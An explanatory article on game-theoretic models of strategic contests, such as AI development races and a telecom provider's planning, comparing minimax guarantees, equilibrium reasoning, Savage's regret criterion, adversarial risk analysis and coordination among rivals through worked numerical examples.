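# Single-adversary and perfect-information models of strategic interaction in AI

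## What the three simplifications assume

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts apply it to contests over artificial intelligence (AI), such as the race between companies to build more capable systems or the rivalry between governments that want to control them. These contests involve many parties, including rival developers, chip suppliers, regulators, investors and foreign ministries, which act at irregular times and keep much of what they do secret. A model that included all of this would usually be too large to solve, so analysts simplify it. Three simplifications are common: merging everyone outside the player they advise into a single opponent, assuming that every move is visible, and having the two sides move in turn. Some business planners make all three at once. The resulting model resembles chess and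 can be analyzed with the search methods programmers use for chess.

### A game with two coins

In matching pennies, two players each put a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and cover it with a hand. Then they lift their hands. If the coins match, the first player wins a dollar from the second; if they differ, the second wins a dollar from the first. The game is small, but describing it takes most of the subject's vocabulary.

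A player is anyone whose choices affect the result. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for a player, here +1 or −1. A strategy is a player's plan, which in a one-move game is just heads or tails, but in a longer game has to cover every situation that might come up. In an example from UC San Diego lecture notes, a player with a strategy for chess could hand it to an agent, who would then play the whole game without further instructions. Apt and Simon (2022) build the formal definition of a game from just these three parts in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*.

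Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If each player picks heads or tails without randomizing, matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium, because the loser would always have won by choosing the other side.

An equilibrium exists once the players may use mixed strategies, that is, choose at random with probabilities they set. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. That player earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average against heads, and 1 − 2p against tails. One of these averages is negative unless p is one half, when both are zero. The same holds for the second player. If both show heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing strategy.

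Zero is also the first player's guaranteed value (also called the maximin or security value), which is the highest average payoff a player can be sure of, whatever the others do. Endriss (2024), in the lecture slides *Zero-Sum Games*, credits the general result to John von Neumann, who proved in 1928 that each player's equilibrium payoff in a two-player zero-sum game equals that player's guaranteed value. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy. An opponent may know that the coin is fair, as long as they cannot see how it landed.

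### Three separate assumptions

The first simplification replaces everyone and everything outside the player being advised with a single imagined player, called the environment player. A single-adversary model also assumes that this player tries to make the advised player do as badly as possible. It therefore assumes both that the outsiders act as one and that they are hostile. Endriss introduces the guaranteed value in this way, by describing a player against whom all the others conspire. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of an ideal AI agent, starts instead with an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment. This is already a two-player game if the environment stands for a rational opponent. Merging the outsiders and treating them as hostile makes the game zero-sum by construction, whatever the outsiders' real payoffs may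 be.

The second simplification is perfect information, which means that every player has seen every earlier move when choosing. The third is that the game is turn-based, so only one player moves at a time and the next player sees that move before replying. Chess has both features, which makes them easy to confuse. Repeated matching pennies has perfect information in this sense but is not turn-based, because both players remember every earlier round but choose at the same time in the current one.

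Whether a real contest is turn-based depends on the observation delay, the time between a player's move and its rivals learning of it, and not on the calendar dates of the moves. If one developer starts a large training run in January, and a second has to set its own budget in March but does not hear of the run until July, the second developer is choosing as though the two had moved simultaneously.

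### Solving the game from the end

Endriss gives a zero-sum game in which each side has two moves. The advised player picks a row and the environment player picks a column. The table shows the advised player's payoff, and the environment player gets the negative of that payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | −3 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the advised player moves first and the environment player sees the move. The game then forms a tree with two branches that each split in two, with a payoff at each of the four ends. Backward induction starts from the ends. After Top, the environment player compares 5 with −3 and chooses Right, so Top is worth −3. After Bottom, it compares 0 with 2 and chooses Left, so Bottom is worth 0. The advised player therefore chooses Bottom. It can't count on getting 5 from Top, because a hostile opponent who sees Top will choose Right.

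This alternation of worst replies and best choices is minimax. Apt and Simon state the procedure for a finite tree of any size and any number of players. Take a position from which every move ends the game, and let the player whose turn it is choose the move with the best result for that player. Write that result on the position, delete the moves below it, and repeat until only the starting point remains. For a two-player zero-sum game with n rounds, Hutter writes the same calculation as one nested expression:

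max(y₁) min(o₁) … max(yₙ) min(oₙ) V(y₁o₁…yₙoₙ)

Here the y's are the advised player's moves, the o's are the opponent's, and V is the value of the finished game to the advised player.

### Why the answer is a guarantee

A strategy's worst-case payoff is the lowest payoff (an average, if the strategy is mixed) that the advised player could get from it, across everything the environment player could do. Minimax picks the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, v.

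The real outsiders may be greedy, friendly, confused or inactive. If the environment player has every move that they have, any combination of moves they make is already on the list, so the payoff is at least v. If they act at random, the average payoff is still at least v, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. The imaginary enemy is only a way of finding the lowest entry, so the argument doesn't require the real outsiders to be hostile.

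It does need the list to be complete. If a regulator can withdraw a licence and the model has no such move, v guarantees nothing. The model must also be right about the advised player's options, payoffs and what it will be able to see. Giving the environment player too much, such as moves that no outsider has or coordination that real rivals could not manage, may make v lower than necessary, but v is still true. Giving the advised player too much may make v false, because the player may be unable to carry out the plan that v relies on. For example, nobody can carry out a plan to answer a rival's launch if they hear of the launch a year late. Perfect information therefore combines a cautious assumption, that the outsiders see everything the advised player does, with an optimistic one, that the advised player sees everything they do.

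Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests…*, point out that a player can work out its guaranteed value from its own payoffs alone, whereas reasoning to a Nash equilibrium also requires the opponents' payoffs. The guaranteed value is also easier to compute in two-player games, where linear programming, a standard technique, efficiently finds a strategy with the best guarantee, while no known method efficiently finds mixed equilibria in every such game.

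### Perfect and complete information

Perfect information means that players know every earlier move, including chance moves such as the deal in a card game. Complete information means that every player knows the rules and everyone's options, abilities and payoffs. Either can hold without the other. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because everybody knows the rules and what the pot is worth but nobody sees the other hands. Two firms negotiating a price have perfect but incomplete information, because each hears every offer but neither knows the worst price the other would accept.

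In three papers of 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat ignorance of a rival's payoffs as ignorance of an earlier move in the game. The analyst assumes that chance moves first and deals each player a set of characteristics, including payoffs, which the other players may not fully see, like cards in a hand.

Models of AI races often relax either complete or perfect information and keep the other. In some, developers know each other's abilities and aims but not each other's progress. In others, they can see each other's progress but not each other's abilities. The two kinds of model can give different advice. The guarantee argument needs only part of complete information. It requires a full account of what the outsiders can do, but not of what they want.

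### What turn order is worth

In matching pennies, one player gets +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. If that player has to show a coin first, the opponent chooses the other side, and the player gets −1. A mixed strategy doesn't help, because the opponent sees the coin itself, not just the odds. If the opponent has to show a coin first, the player gets +1. If neither sees the other's coin before choosing, the player's expected payoff is 0 when both play optimally.

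The game in the table above follows the same pattern with less extreme numbers. Backward induction gave the advised player a payoff of 0 for moving first. If the environment player moves first, the advised player can get 5 after Left but only 2 after Right, so the environment player chooses Right and the advised player gets 2. If they move simultaneously, the advised player gets the best worst-case expected payoff by choosing Top with probability 1/5. This gives 5 × 1/5 + 0 × 4/5 = 1 against Left and −3 × 1/5 + 2 × 4/5 = 1 against Right.

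| Value to the advised player | Shows its move first | Both choose at once | Sees the other move, then replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Top or Bottom | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In a zero-sum game, the value of the simultaneous version lies between the values of the two turn-based versions, inclusive. A player who sees the other's move can always ignore it, so seeing the move cannot hurt that player and therefore cannot help the opponent. An analyst who is unsure who will see what can solve both turn-based versions by backward induction and know that the simultaneous value lies in that range. If the two turn-based values are equal, turn order and secrecy don't affect the value. In matching pennies, however, the range runs from the worst possible result to the best, so the analyst learns nothing from it.

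Outside zero-sum games the bracket can fail. In the ultimatum game, which Apt and Simon also analyse, one player proposes how to divide a good in whole percentages, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Backward induction gives the proposer 99 or 100 per cent. The second player ends up with almost nothing despite seeing the proposal before choosing, and would do better to commit in advance to refusing low offers.

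### A floor or a forecast

The guaranteed value is a minimum. What a player actually receives depends on what the others do, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven stress, and can be much higher. In two examples from Endriss, the advised player gets 8 at Top-Left and at Bottom-Right and 0 at the other two corners. Choosing at random with equal odds guarantees it 4. In the first example, the other player gets the negative of these payoffs, so a competent opponent will hold the advised player to 4. In the second, the other player gets 2 at Top-Left, 4 at Bottom-Right and 0 elsewhere, so both players want to avoid the corners that pay 0. If they could talk, they would presumably settle on Bottom-Right, and the advised player would get 8. A single-adversary model treats the two examples as the same game because it leaves out the other player's payoffs, which are the only difference between them.

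Equilibrium reasoning has the opposite weakness. Top-Left and Bottom-Right are both Nash equilibria of the friendly version. If the advised player aims for the first while the other aims for the second, they land on Top-Right and both get 0, well below the 4 that was available. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) objects to the usual practice in AI research of using equilibrium analysis to predict what agents will do, because it gives an agent who relies on it no guarantee.

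Opponents also make mistakes. Hutter notes that minimax is optimal only when both sides play rationally, and that a player who spots a weakness in the other's past moves could do better by departing from minimax. Stanford's *Games*, slides from a course on AI, includes a small game tree that illustrates this. The first player has three options, and the opponent then chooses between −50 and 50 after the first, 1 and 3 after the second, or −5 and 15 after the third. Minimax selects the second option, which guarantees at least 1. Against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, the second option averages 2 and the third averages 5.

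The same move can be good advice for a player but a doubtful prediction of what real players will do. In Apt and Simon's six-step version of the centipede game, two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. If the first player stops at once, the payoffs are 1 and 0; if both continue to the end, they are 6 and 5. At every step, the player whose turn it is does slightly better by stopping than by letting the other stop next, so by backward induction the first player should stop immediately. This is good advice for a first player who wants to guarantee a positive payoff, because continuing risks 0. But real players might not stop, and Apt and Simon report that critics use the example to question this kind of solution. They add that people do not often play an equilibrium in experiments with the ultimatum game.

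The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates the question of whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from the question of whether the theory predicts what people do. The same distinction applies to every model that treats all outsiders as one adversary, makes every move visible and has the sides take turns. Someone using such a model may want a payoff that the advised player can count on, or a prediction of what the rivals, regulators and suppliers will do.

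## A company planning against the rest of the world

In *Game-Of-Goals*, Khan and Ghose (2025) apply all three simplifications to business strategy. They want to help a company choose a plan that will hold up against its competitors, suppliers, government and regulators, which they merge into one environment player. Their example is a telecom provider considering a heavy discount on fast internet access to win customers quickly. Competitors could copy the discount. The provider could then sell shares to the public to pay for a longer price war, and the competitors could raise more money through mergers. Khan and Ghose search through such chains of moves and replies for the plan that holds up best.

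### From goals to moves

The method starts from a goal tree, a diagram that breaks a broad goal into smaller ones. Some goals require the company to achieve all of the smaller goals beneath them, while others require only one. For example, a provider that wants more customers might need either a lower price or a better network. The company uses the method to choose between such alternatives.

Each position in the game is a list of facts that are true or false, such as "the discount is running". Condition-action rules determine which facts a player can change, and when. One rule might let a provider with cash in reserve start a discount, and another might let a regulator open an inquiry once a discount is running. Everything the company knows about the outsiders' behavior has to go into the environment player's rules, which leave out the outsiders' own aims, as in any single-adversary model.

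After each action, a procedure called state update adds the action's effects to the list of facts. It keeps as many old facts as it can without contradicting those effects or fixed background constraints, such as company policies and legal requirements. If someone turns off a light, the only fact it must remove is that the light was on. Other actions have more than one possible result. Suppose a provider is running a discount, its debt is below its bank's limit, and it can't pay for a new network while both remain true. If it starts building the network, either the discount ends or the debt goes over the limit. State update produces a separate position for each outcome and doesn't assign them probabilities.

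Khan and Ghose deal with this uncertainty by giving each action the value of its worst possible result. They compare their trees to those for backgammon, but backgammon programs usually average over the rolls of the dice. Taking the minimum assumes that chance, like the outsiders, always produces the worst result for the company. An action that leads to a position worth 10 in 99 cases out of 100, and to a position worth 0 in the other case, therefore has a value of 0. The same rule applies to the company's own actions, so a plan can look bad because of the outsiders, bad luck or both.

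Unlike a chess game, a company usually has no planned end, so the search goes a set number of moves deep and scores the positions it reaches by counting the facts that differ from the goal. If the goal requires three facts and only one is true, the position is at a distance of two from the goal. Because these scores are estimates, they weaken the guarantee that minimax gives in a finished game. For example, a provider could reach its goal at the last position searched and lose it one move later. The count also gives a trivial missing fact the same weight as a vital one.

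### What the experiment measured

Khan and Ghose try two main search methods. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as ordinary minimax but skips branches that can't affect the choice. If one option guarantees 1, and the search finds a reply that brings another option down to −3, it can skip the remaining replies to that second option. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many random continuations and estimates a position's value from how they end. This takes less work, but a random sample can miss the most damaging reply.

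Khan and Ghose ran the experiment on randomly generated 3-SAT problems, not data from companies. A 3-SAT problem is a logic puzzle made up of clauses with three true-or-false variables each, and a solution has to make every clause true at once. The problems had 60 or 65 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, so they ranged from about 210 to about 357 clauses. The simulated company started from random facts and used its rules to pursue subgoals, while the simulated environment blocked some of them.

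Computing time rose exponentially with search depth for both minimax and Monte Carlo tree search, and more steeply for minimax. A third method, which treated the contest as a game with dice, was faster than either. Khan and Ghose conclude that Monte Carlo tree search is the best overall choice for business planning, but the experiment supports only the claim that it took less time than minimax on these problems. They did not measure how often each method chose a good plan, or compare the plans with those of human managers or a simpler rule. Their claim that the dice method gives up accuracy for speed is reasonable but untested. The two problem sizes are also too close together to show how computing time would grow for a company with hundreds of relevant facts.

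### Discount or build

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the simplifications affect the advice. A provider can discount its service or build a better network. Discounting earns 10, minus 8 if a rival reacts, minus 5 if a regulator reacts and minus 3 if a supplier reacts. Building earns 4, minus 1 for each outsider that reacts.

| Who reacts | Discount | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 4 |
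| Supplier | 7 | 3 |
| Regulator | 5 | 3 |
| Regulator and supplier | 2 | 2 |
| Rival | 2 | 3 |
| Rival and supplier | −1 | 2 |
| Rival and regulator | −3 | 2 |
| All three | −6 | 1 |

The worst cases are −6 for discounting and 1 for building, so minimax builds. A provider that has some idea of how likely the reactions are could reach a different answer. Suppose the regulator and the supplier each react with probability 0.1, whichever option the provider chooses, and the rival reacts with probability p. The expected payoffs are:

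Discount: 10 − 8p − 0.5 − 0.3 = 9.2 − 8p

Build: 4 − p − 0.1 − 0.1 = 3.8 − p

Discounting is better on average unless p is above 5.4/7, or about 0.77. If the rival has an even chance of reacting, discounting averages 5.2 and building averages 3.3. A provider that follows minimax builds, giving up 1.9 on average to avoid results that may be rare.

### Testing the reasons for each simplification

Khan and Ghose call merging all outsiders into one environment player a convenient abstraction. This player makes the competitors' hostile moves and any moves by suppliers, government and regulators that could hurt the company. The resulting worst case is sound only if the environment player can combine all these moves, and it is not a forecast. In the example, the payoff of −6 requires three organizations to react to the same discount, but the model does not represent whether any of them would want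 to.

They defend perfect information as "generally valid" because any move that hurts the company, or at least its effects, "will ultimately be visible". But minimax requires the company to see each move before making its own next decision. Suppose the provider can withdraw the discount as soon as it sees a reaction, which halves the damage from each one, but cannot back out of a half-built network. If every reaction is visible at once, the worst case for discounting is 10 − 4 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 2. This is better than the 1 for building, so minimax now favors discounting. But suppose the rival signs its customers in secret, the regulator opens a confidential inquiry and the supplier waits until the contract is up for renewal. The provider then finds out only when the damage is complete, so the true worst case is still −6. All of the moves were ultimately visible, yet the model favored the riskier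 option and wrongly gave its minimum payoff as 2. Models discussed later, in which AI developers learn of each other's progress late, quantify the harm from such delays.

A company may also see the effects of a move without seeing the move itself. If its sales drop, a rival may have cut its price, or customers may have lost interest. A plan that assumes perfect information includes a separate reply for each case, but the company may not know which one to use.

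Khan and Ghose admit that real companies don't take turns, but they keep the assumption because it allows much useful analysis without a more complex model. They may be right, but the assumption can make the environment player too weak. If the rival, the regulator and the supplier share a turn and only one of them can act in it, the worst thing that can happen after a discount is that the rival reacts. The worst-case payoffs are then 2 for discounting and 3 for building. Building is still the minimax choice, but neither number is a guarantee, because the three organizations are separate and can all act in the same week. The model overstates the worst-case payoff by 8 for discounting and by 2 for building.

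If discounting earned 12 instead of 10, the number of reactions allowed would also change the advice. The worst case for discounting would be 4 with one reaction and −4 with three, so a planner who allows one reaction would discount, while a planner who allows all three would build. The two planners disagree whenever discounting earns between 11 and 17 before reactions. Some programs for board games with several players deliberately make a similar simplification, letting only one opponent reply to save time.

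Giving the environment player more turns doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company can move between those turns and may escape damage that would really have come all at once. A better fix is to write rules that treat a combination, such as "the rival and the regulator both react", as a single action. Khan and Ghose's framework allows this, but the number of actions grows quickly. Three outsiders who can each react or not produce eight combinations, while ten outsiders with three options each produce 59,049. The search has to cover all of them at every environment turn, and leaving combinations out to keep it manageable can make the guarantee false.

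### Wald's rule and Savage's objection

Even with a complete and correct model, the provider must still decide whether to choose by the worst case. Statisticians argued about this question in the mid-twentieth century. Abraham Wald studied how to act on incomplete evidence, for example how many naval shells to test before judging a method of firing them. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald proposed as early as 1939 that a statistician without prior probabilities should minimize the largest expected loss. He later noticed that this problem has the same form as a two-player zero-sum game against Nature.

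Wald wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the statistician's risk, but that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because Nature's choice is unknown. He thought that in many problems prior probabilities either do not exist or are unknown to the decision maker. This is also the best argument for using an environment player in business. The planner only has to believe that there is no sound basis for saying how likely regulators and suppliers are to react, not that they are conspiring.

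Leonard Savage had worked with Wald's ideas during the war and admired them, but in a 1951 review he called Wald's form of the rule ultra-pessimistic. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrates the objection with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 from injury if it is not. Under the worst-case rule, the owner replaces the ladder. Free tests would not change that decision unless they ruled out a defect entirely, because the worst case of using the ladder would still be −10. Someone who goes by expected payoff would use it once the chance of a defect fell below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

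The objection also applies to the telecom provider. If the regulator has ignored fifty similar discounts, that is evidence that it will ignore the next one. But it could still react, so the worst case is still −6 and minimax still recommends building. Market research is of no use to a planner who follows minimax unless it rules out a reaction completely.

Savage kept a version of worst-case reasoning in which the loss from an action is the difference between what it earned and what the best action would have earned in the same circumstances. He called this loss regret, though only half-heartedly. In the example, a provider that discounts has its largest regret when all three outsiders react, because it gets −6 and could have had 1, a regret of 7. A provider that builds has its largest regret when nobody reacts, because it gets 4 and could have had 10, a regret of 6. Savage also allows mixed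 strategies. If the provider discounts with probability 6/13 and builds otherwise, its expected regret is never above 42/13, or about 3.2, and no other mixture has a lower maximum. A provider that maximizes its worst-case payoff would build every time, while one that minimizes its worst-case regret would discount or build with almost equal probability, because regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

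Even this version can fail in business. Savage describes a maker of paper napkins who has to decide how much to spend on checking quality but doesn't know how the public will respond to better or worse napkins. If he considers every possible response and applies the minimax rule strictly, he has to leave the napkin business. Savage thought that people in this position have to use personal probabilities for the public's response, but can use minimax for the quality of the napkins, which sampling can settle. A telecom provider could similarly ask for a guarantee against equipment failures, which it can test for, and use probabilities for its rivals' reactions.

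### Putting probabilities on opponents' moves

Savage's personal probabilities are easiest to accept for things that can't anticipate the decision-maker's actions, such as ladders. A rival's reaction may depend on what it expects the provider to do. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combined statistical risk analysis with game theory to deal with intelligent opponents, and listed corporate competition among its applications. In this method, a single decision-maker assigns probabilities to what each opponent will do and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

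The probabilities come from a model of the opponent's own decision, as described in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020). The analyst lists the opponent's options and assigns probabilities to what the opponent might want and believe. A computer then draws wants and beliefs at random from those probabilities and works out the opponent's best action for each draw. If the best action is to react in 600 of 1,000 draws, the analyst uses 0.6 as the probability of a reaction.

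Suppose the provider believes that matching a discount would cost its rival 4 and let the rival keep customers worth between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. The rival will match if those customers are worth more than 4, which has a probability of 0.6. If the probabilities for the regulator and supplier are still 0.1, discounting is worth 4.4. The provider should estimate the rival's reaction to building separately, because the rival may care less about a new network. If the rival is certain to ignore the network, building is worth 3.8, and discounting is better as long as the probability that the rival matches the discount is below 0.675. The earlier threshold of 0.77 applies only if the rival is equally likely to react to either option.

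Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends to produce "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes that opponents will do the most damaging thing they can. This criticism fits the environment player but not a Nash equilibrium, in which an opponent has no reason to hurt the company unless it gains by doing so. They object to equilibrium models because these usually require the players to know each other's payoffs and beliefs, which competitors have good reasons to hide.

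Planning with probabilities can make a company more cautious. *Personalized Pricing Decisions Through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (García Rasines, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) works out a price for a retailer whose product costs 5 to supply. In the first case, the retailer knows that its competitor will charge 30 and that the customer will take the cheaper offer, so it charges 29.5. When the customer's behavior is uncertain, the best price falls to 26, with an 88 per cent chance of a sale. When the competitor's price is uncertain too, it falls to 21, with a 63 per cent chance. The expected profit, which is the margin times the chance of a sale, is about 24.5 in the first case, 18.5 in the second and 10 in the third.

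These cases compare full knowledge with uncertainty and do not include a worst-case planner, but one can easily be added. If the customer always chooses the cheaper offer and the competitor also has a cost of 5, the competitor can charge 5, so the retailer cannot be sure of a profit at any price. Every price from 5 upwards then has a guaranteed value of 0, and a minimax planner has no reason to prefer one to another. The probabilistic method recommends 21, though this may not be a good price in a real shop, because the calculation uses assumed figures for the customer and the competitor rather than sales data.

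### When the probabilities are guesses

A defender of worst-case planning can reply that adversarial risk analysis starts from numbers that nobody knows. Banks and colleagues admit that the probability of an opponent's action is the hardest input to obtain, partly because the rival's choice depends on what it expects the provider to do, which depends on what it thinks the provider expects of the rival, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest following this chain until the analyst has no more useful information, then using a distribution that favors no particular answer. The decision therefore still depends on a guess, though less directly.

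Some evidence suggests that people's guesses about opponents are unreliable. In 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people to forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days (*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, 2024). Participants first gave the probability that the person would act, then estimated the lowest chance of success at which that person would be willing to act and the actual chance of success. Someone who puts the actual chance above the required one should also think that action is more likely than not. About 30 per cent of the first forecasts clashed with the participant's later answers in this way, and nearly 64 per cent of participants had at least one clash. Repeating the forecast after the detailed questions helped only a little.

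A clash does not show which of the answers was wrong, so the experiment is evidence of inconsistency but not direct evidence of bad forecasts. Supporters of adversarial risk analysis see such results as a reason to build the forecast from its parts. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues propose this for experts who have to predict what competitors will do. Building the forecast this way makes it agree with the expert's stated reasons but does not ensure that those reasons are correct.

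Savage gave one of the better arguments for planning against the worst case. He imagined an adviser who is sure, from long experience or a broker's tip, that some other action is better than the minimax one. Savage would answer that he knows the most he can lose with the minimax action, and that the adviser can't say the same of the alternative. He might give this answer even if his own probabilities favored the adviser, because he might not trust them enough to act on them. He found the argument convincing when that maximum loss was small and the possible loss from the alternative was serious and many times larger. A provider that could survive a payoff of 1 but not one of −6 is in that position.

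The reply is weaker when the decision does not need precise probabilities. In the example, discounting has the higher expected payoff whenever 7 times the rival's probability, plus 4 times the regulator's, plus 2 times the supplier's, is less than 6. If the rival reacts with probability 0.5, the probabilities for the regulator and the supplier can both rise from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the choice. A planner who is confident that both of these are below 0.4 doesn't need more precise estimates. If the plausible probabilities give values on both sides of 6, expected payoffs do not determine the choice, and a guarantee becomes more attractive.

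Worst-case planners also make guesses, but their guesses are harder to see. They must decide whether a reaction by the rival costs 8 or 12, and which hostile moves to include. Few telecom providers plan for the government to seize their network without compensation, although many governments could pass a law allowing it. If the planner includes that move, the worst case may be equally terrible for every option, as it was for the napkin maker. Leaving it out has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero.

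Both sides also need to consider whether the outsiders will react together. García Rasines and colleagues treat competitors' prices as independent, which they consider reasonable if the competitors aren't colluding. In the discount example, independence doesn't change the expected payoff, because the losses add up, but it does change the chance of disaster. If the rival reacts with probability 0.5 and the regulator and supplier with probability 0.1 each, all three react in one case out of 200 when they act independently. If the regulator and supplier react only together, and only when the rival does, all three react in one case out of 10.

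Suppose a reaction by all three outsiders would bankrupt the provider, making the payoff −100 instead of −6. With independent reactions, the average payoff from discounting falls from 5.2 to about 4.7, still well above the 3.3 from building. With linked reactions, it falls to −4.2, far below the payoff from building. The probability that each outsider reacts is the same in both calculations.

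## Two rivals against one player, with and without coordination

In the telecom example, discounting was much riskier when the outsiders' reactions were linked. Those reactions were random, but rivals who try to do damage may also gain from coordinating. Merging the rivals into one environment player means assuming that they can always coordinate. A version of matching pennies with two rivals shows when this assumption changes the answer.

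### Three coins

The advised player and two rivals each choose heads or tails without seeing the others' choices. The player gets 0 if all three choices match, and 1 otherwise. The rivals want to minimize this payoff.

Suppose a single merged rival controls both of the rivals' coins. It tosses a third coin in secret and turns both coins to whichever side comes up. Whatever the player chooses, both coins match that choice half the time, so the player averages 1/2. The merged rival can't push the average lower, because the player can also choose by tossing a coin. The player then gets 1 half the time when the rival's two coins show the same side, and every time when they show different sides.

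Now suppose the rivals choose separately, the first showing heads with probability p and the second with probability q. Both show heads with probability pq, and both show tails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The player's average payoffs are:

Heads: 1 − pq

Tails: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

A player who knows p and q will choose the side with the higher average. To keep that average down, the rivals need both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be large, but raising one tends to lower the other. Their product is p(1 − p) times q(1 − q). Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) cannot both exceed 1/4. The player can therefore always get an average of at least 3/4. If both rivals toss fair coins, the player averages exactly 3/4 on either side.

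*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) obtains the same 3/4 as one case in a longer proof. Farina (2021) works through the game from the rivals' side in the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*. The rivals succeed with probability 1/4 if they randomize separately and 1/2 if they randomize together, because separate coins land on different sides half the time.

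A player whose rivals can't coordinate is guaranteed only 1/2, not 3/4, just as against the merged rival. Suppose the player shows heads with probability r. If both rivals show heads, the player averages 1 − r, and if both show tails, the player averages r. One of these is always 1/2 or less. The rivals can match without any signal, for example if both always show heads out of habit.

### Two questions with different answers

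Merging the rivals gives the right guaranteed value because, for any given strategy, some fixed combination of moves, such as heads and heads, does as much harm as possible, and the rivals don't need a random signal to play it.

A player's punishment value, also called the minmax or threat value, is the lowest expected payoff the rivals can hold the player to when the player knows their odds and makes the best reply. Here the rivals have to be unpredictable, and they need a shared signal to be unpredictable together. The punishment value is 1/2 in the merged model but 3/4 when the rivals randomize independently. With a single opponent, the punishment value equals the guaranteed value by von Neumann's theorem, so the two are easy to confuse.

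The difference can change a decision. Suppose the player can stay out of the game and collect 0.6. A player who wants a guaranteed payoff should stay out, but one with good evidence that the rivals toss separate fair coins should play, because the average payoff is then 0.75. If the rivals share a signal in a fraction c of rounds and toss separate coins in the rest, the average is 3/4 − c/4, so playing is better when c is below 0.6.

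### From coalitions to teams

The idea of merging outsiders into one player is nearly as old as game theory. To measure what a coalition could gain by working together, von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined it playing a two-player zero-sum game against everyone else, with each side acting as one player (*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, 2007, first published in 1944). Their characteristic function gives the value of that game for every possible coalition.

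Suppose that in the three-coin game the rivals share a prize of 1 when both match the player, and that players can pay each other. The player alone can secure 1/2 on average, and so can the two rivals together. But the player and either rival can together secure 1, because they can always show opposite sides, so recruiting one rival would add 1/2 to what the player can secure alone. A single-adversary model leaves out this option because it treats the rivals as a single opponent.

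Payments between players aren't always possible, so Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, asked what a coalition can secure for each of its members separately. He defined a coalition as α-effective for a set of payoffs if it has a strategy that gives every member at least their payoff, whatever the outsiders do. It is β-effective if it can reply to each of the outsiders' strategies in a way that gives every member at least that much, though the reply may depend on the strategy.

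In Aumann's example, a coalition of two faces one outsider. Each entry in the table shows the two members' payoffs.

| | Outsider plays left | Outsider plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition plays top | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Coalition plays bottom | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If the coalition knows how the outsider will play, it can always reply in a way that gives both members an average of 0. It plays bottom against left, top against right, and a suitable mixture if the outsider randomizes. If it has to commit first, it can't guarantee 0 to both members, because top may hurt one and bottom may hurt the other. The coalition is therefore β-effective for payoffs of 0 and 0, but not α-effective.

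For a single player the two notions coincide, because Aumann allows the outsiders to randomize together. Both give 1/2 in the three-coin game. The value is 3/4 only if the outsiders have no shared signal, a case von Stengel and Koller (1997) studied in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. Their team is a group of players with identical payoffs facing one opponent. The members can agree in advance on each member's probabilities, but each then draws an action separately. A team-maxmin strategy is the set of probabilities that gives the team the highest average payoff against an opponent who plays a best reply.

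According to *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019), von Stengel and Koller's main result was that every team-maxmin strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, called a team-maxmin equilibrium. No other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. In this equilibrium of the three-coin game, all three players toss fair coins, and the advised player gets 3/4.

The team can do worse in other equilibria. If both rivals show heads and the player shows tails, the player gets 1, yet neither rival can gain by switching alone. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves that a team's worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than its best, even with three players who have two actions each. So an analyst who knows only that the rivals are in equilibrium can't tell whether the player will get 3/4 or 1, though the player's guaranteed value is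 still 1/2.

### How much a team loses without a signal

Basilico and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the team's payoff with a shared signal by its payoff without one. They call this ratio the price of uncorrelation. In the three-coin game it is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. With payoffs between 0 and 1, n players including the opponent, and m actions each, it can't exceed m^(n−2). Some games reach this limit, including the three-coin game and its versions with more rivals. If all the rivals have to match the player to bring the payoff down to 0, they can hold the player to the following averages:

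| Number of rivals | With a shared signal | With separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1,023/1,024 |

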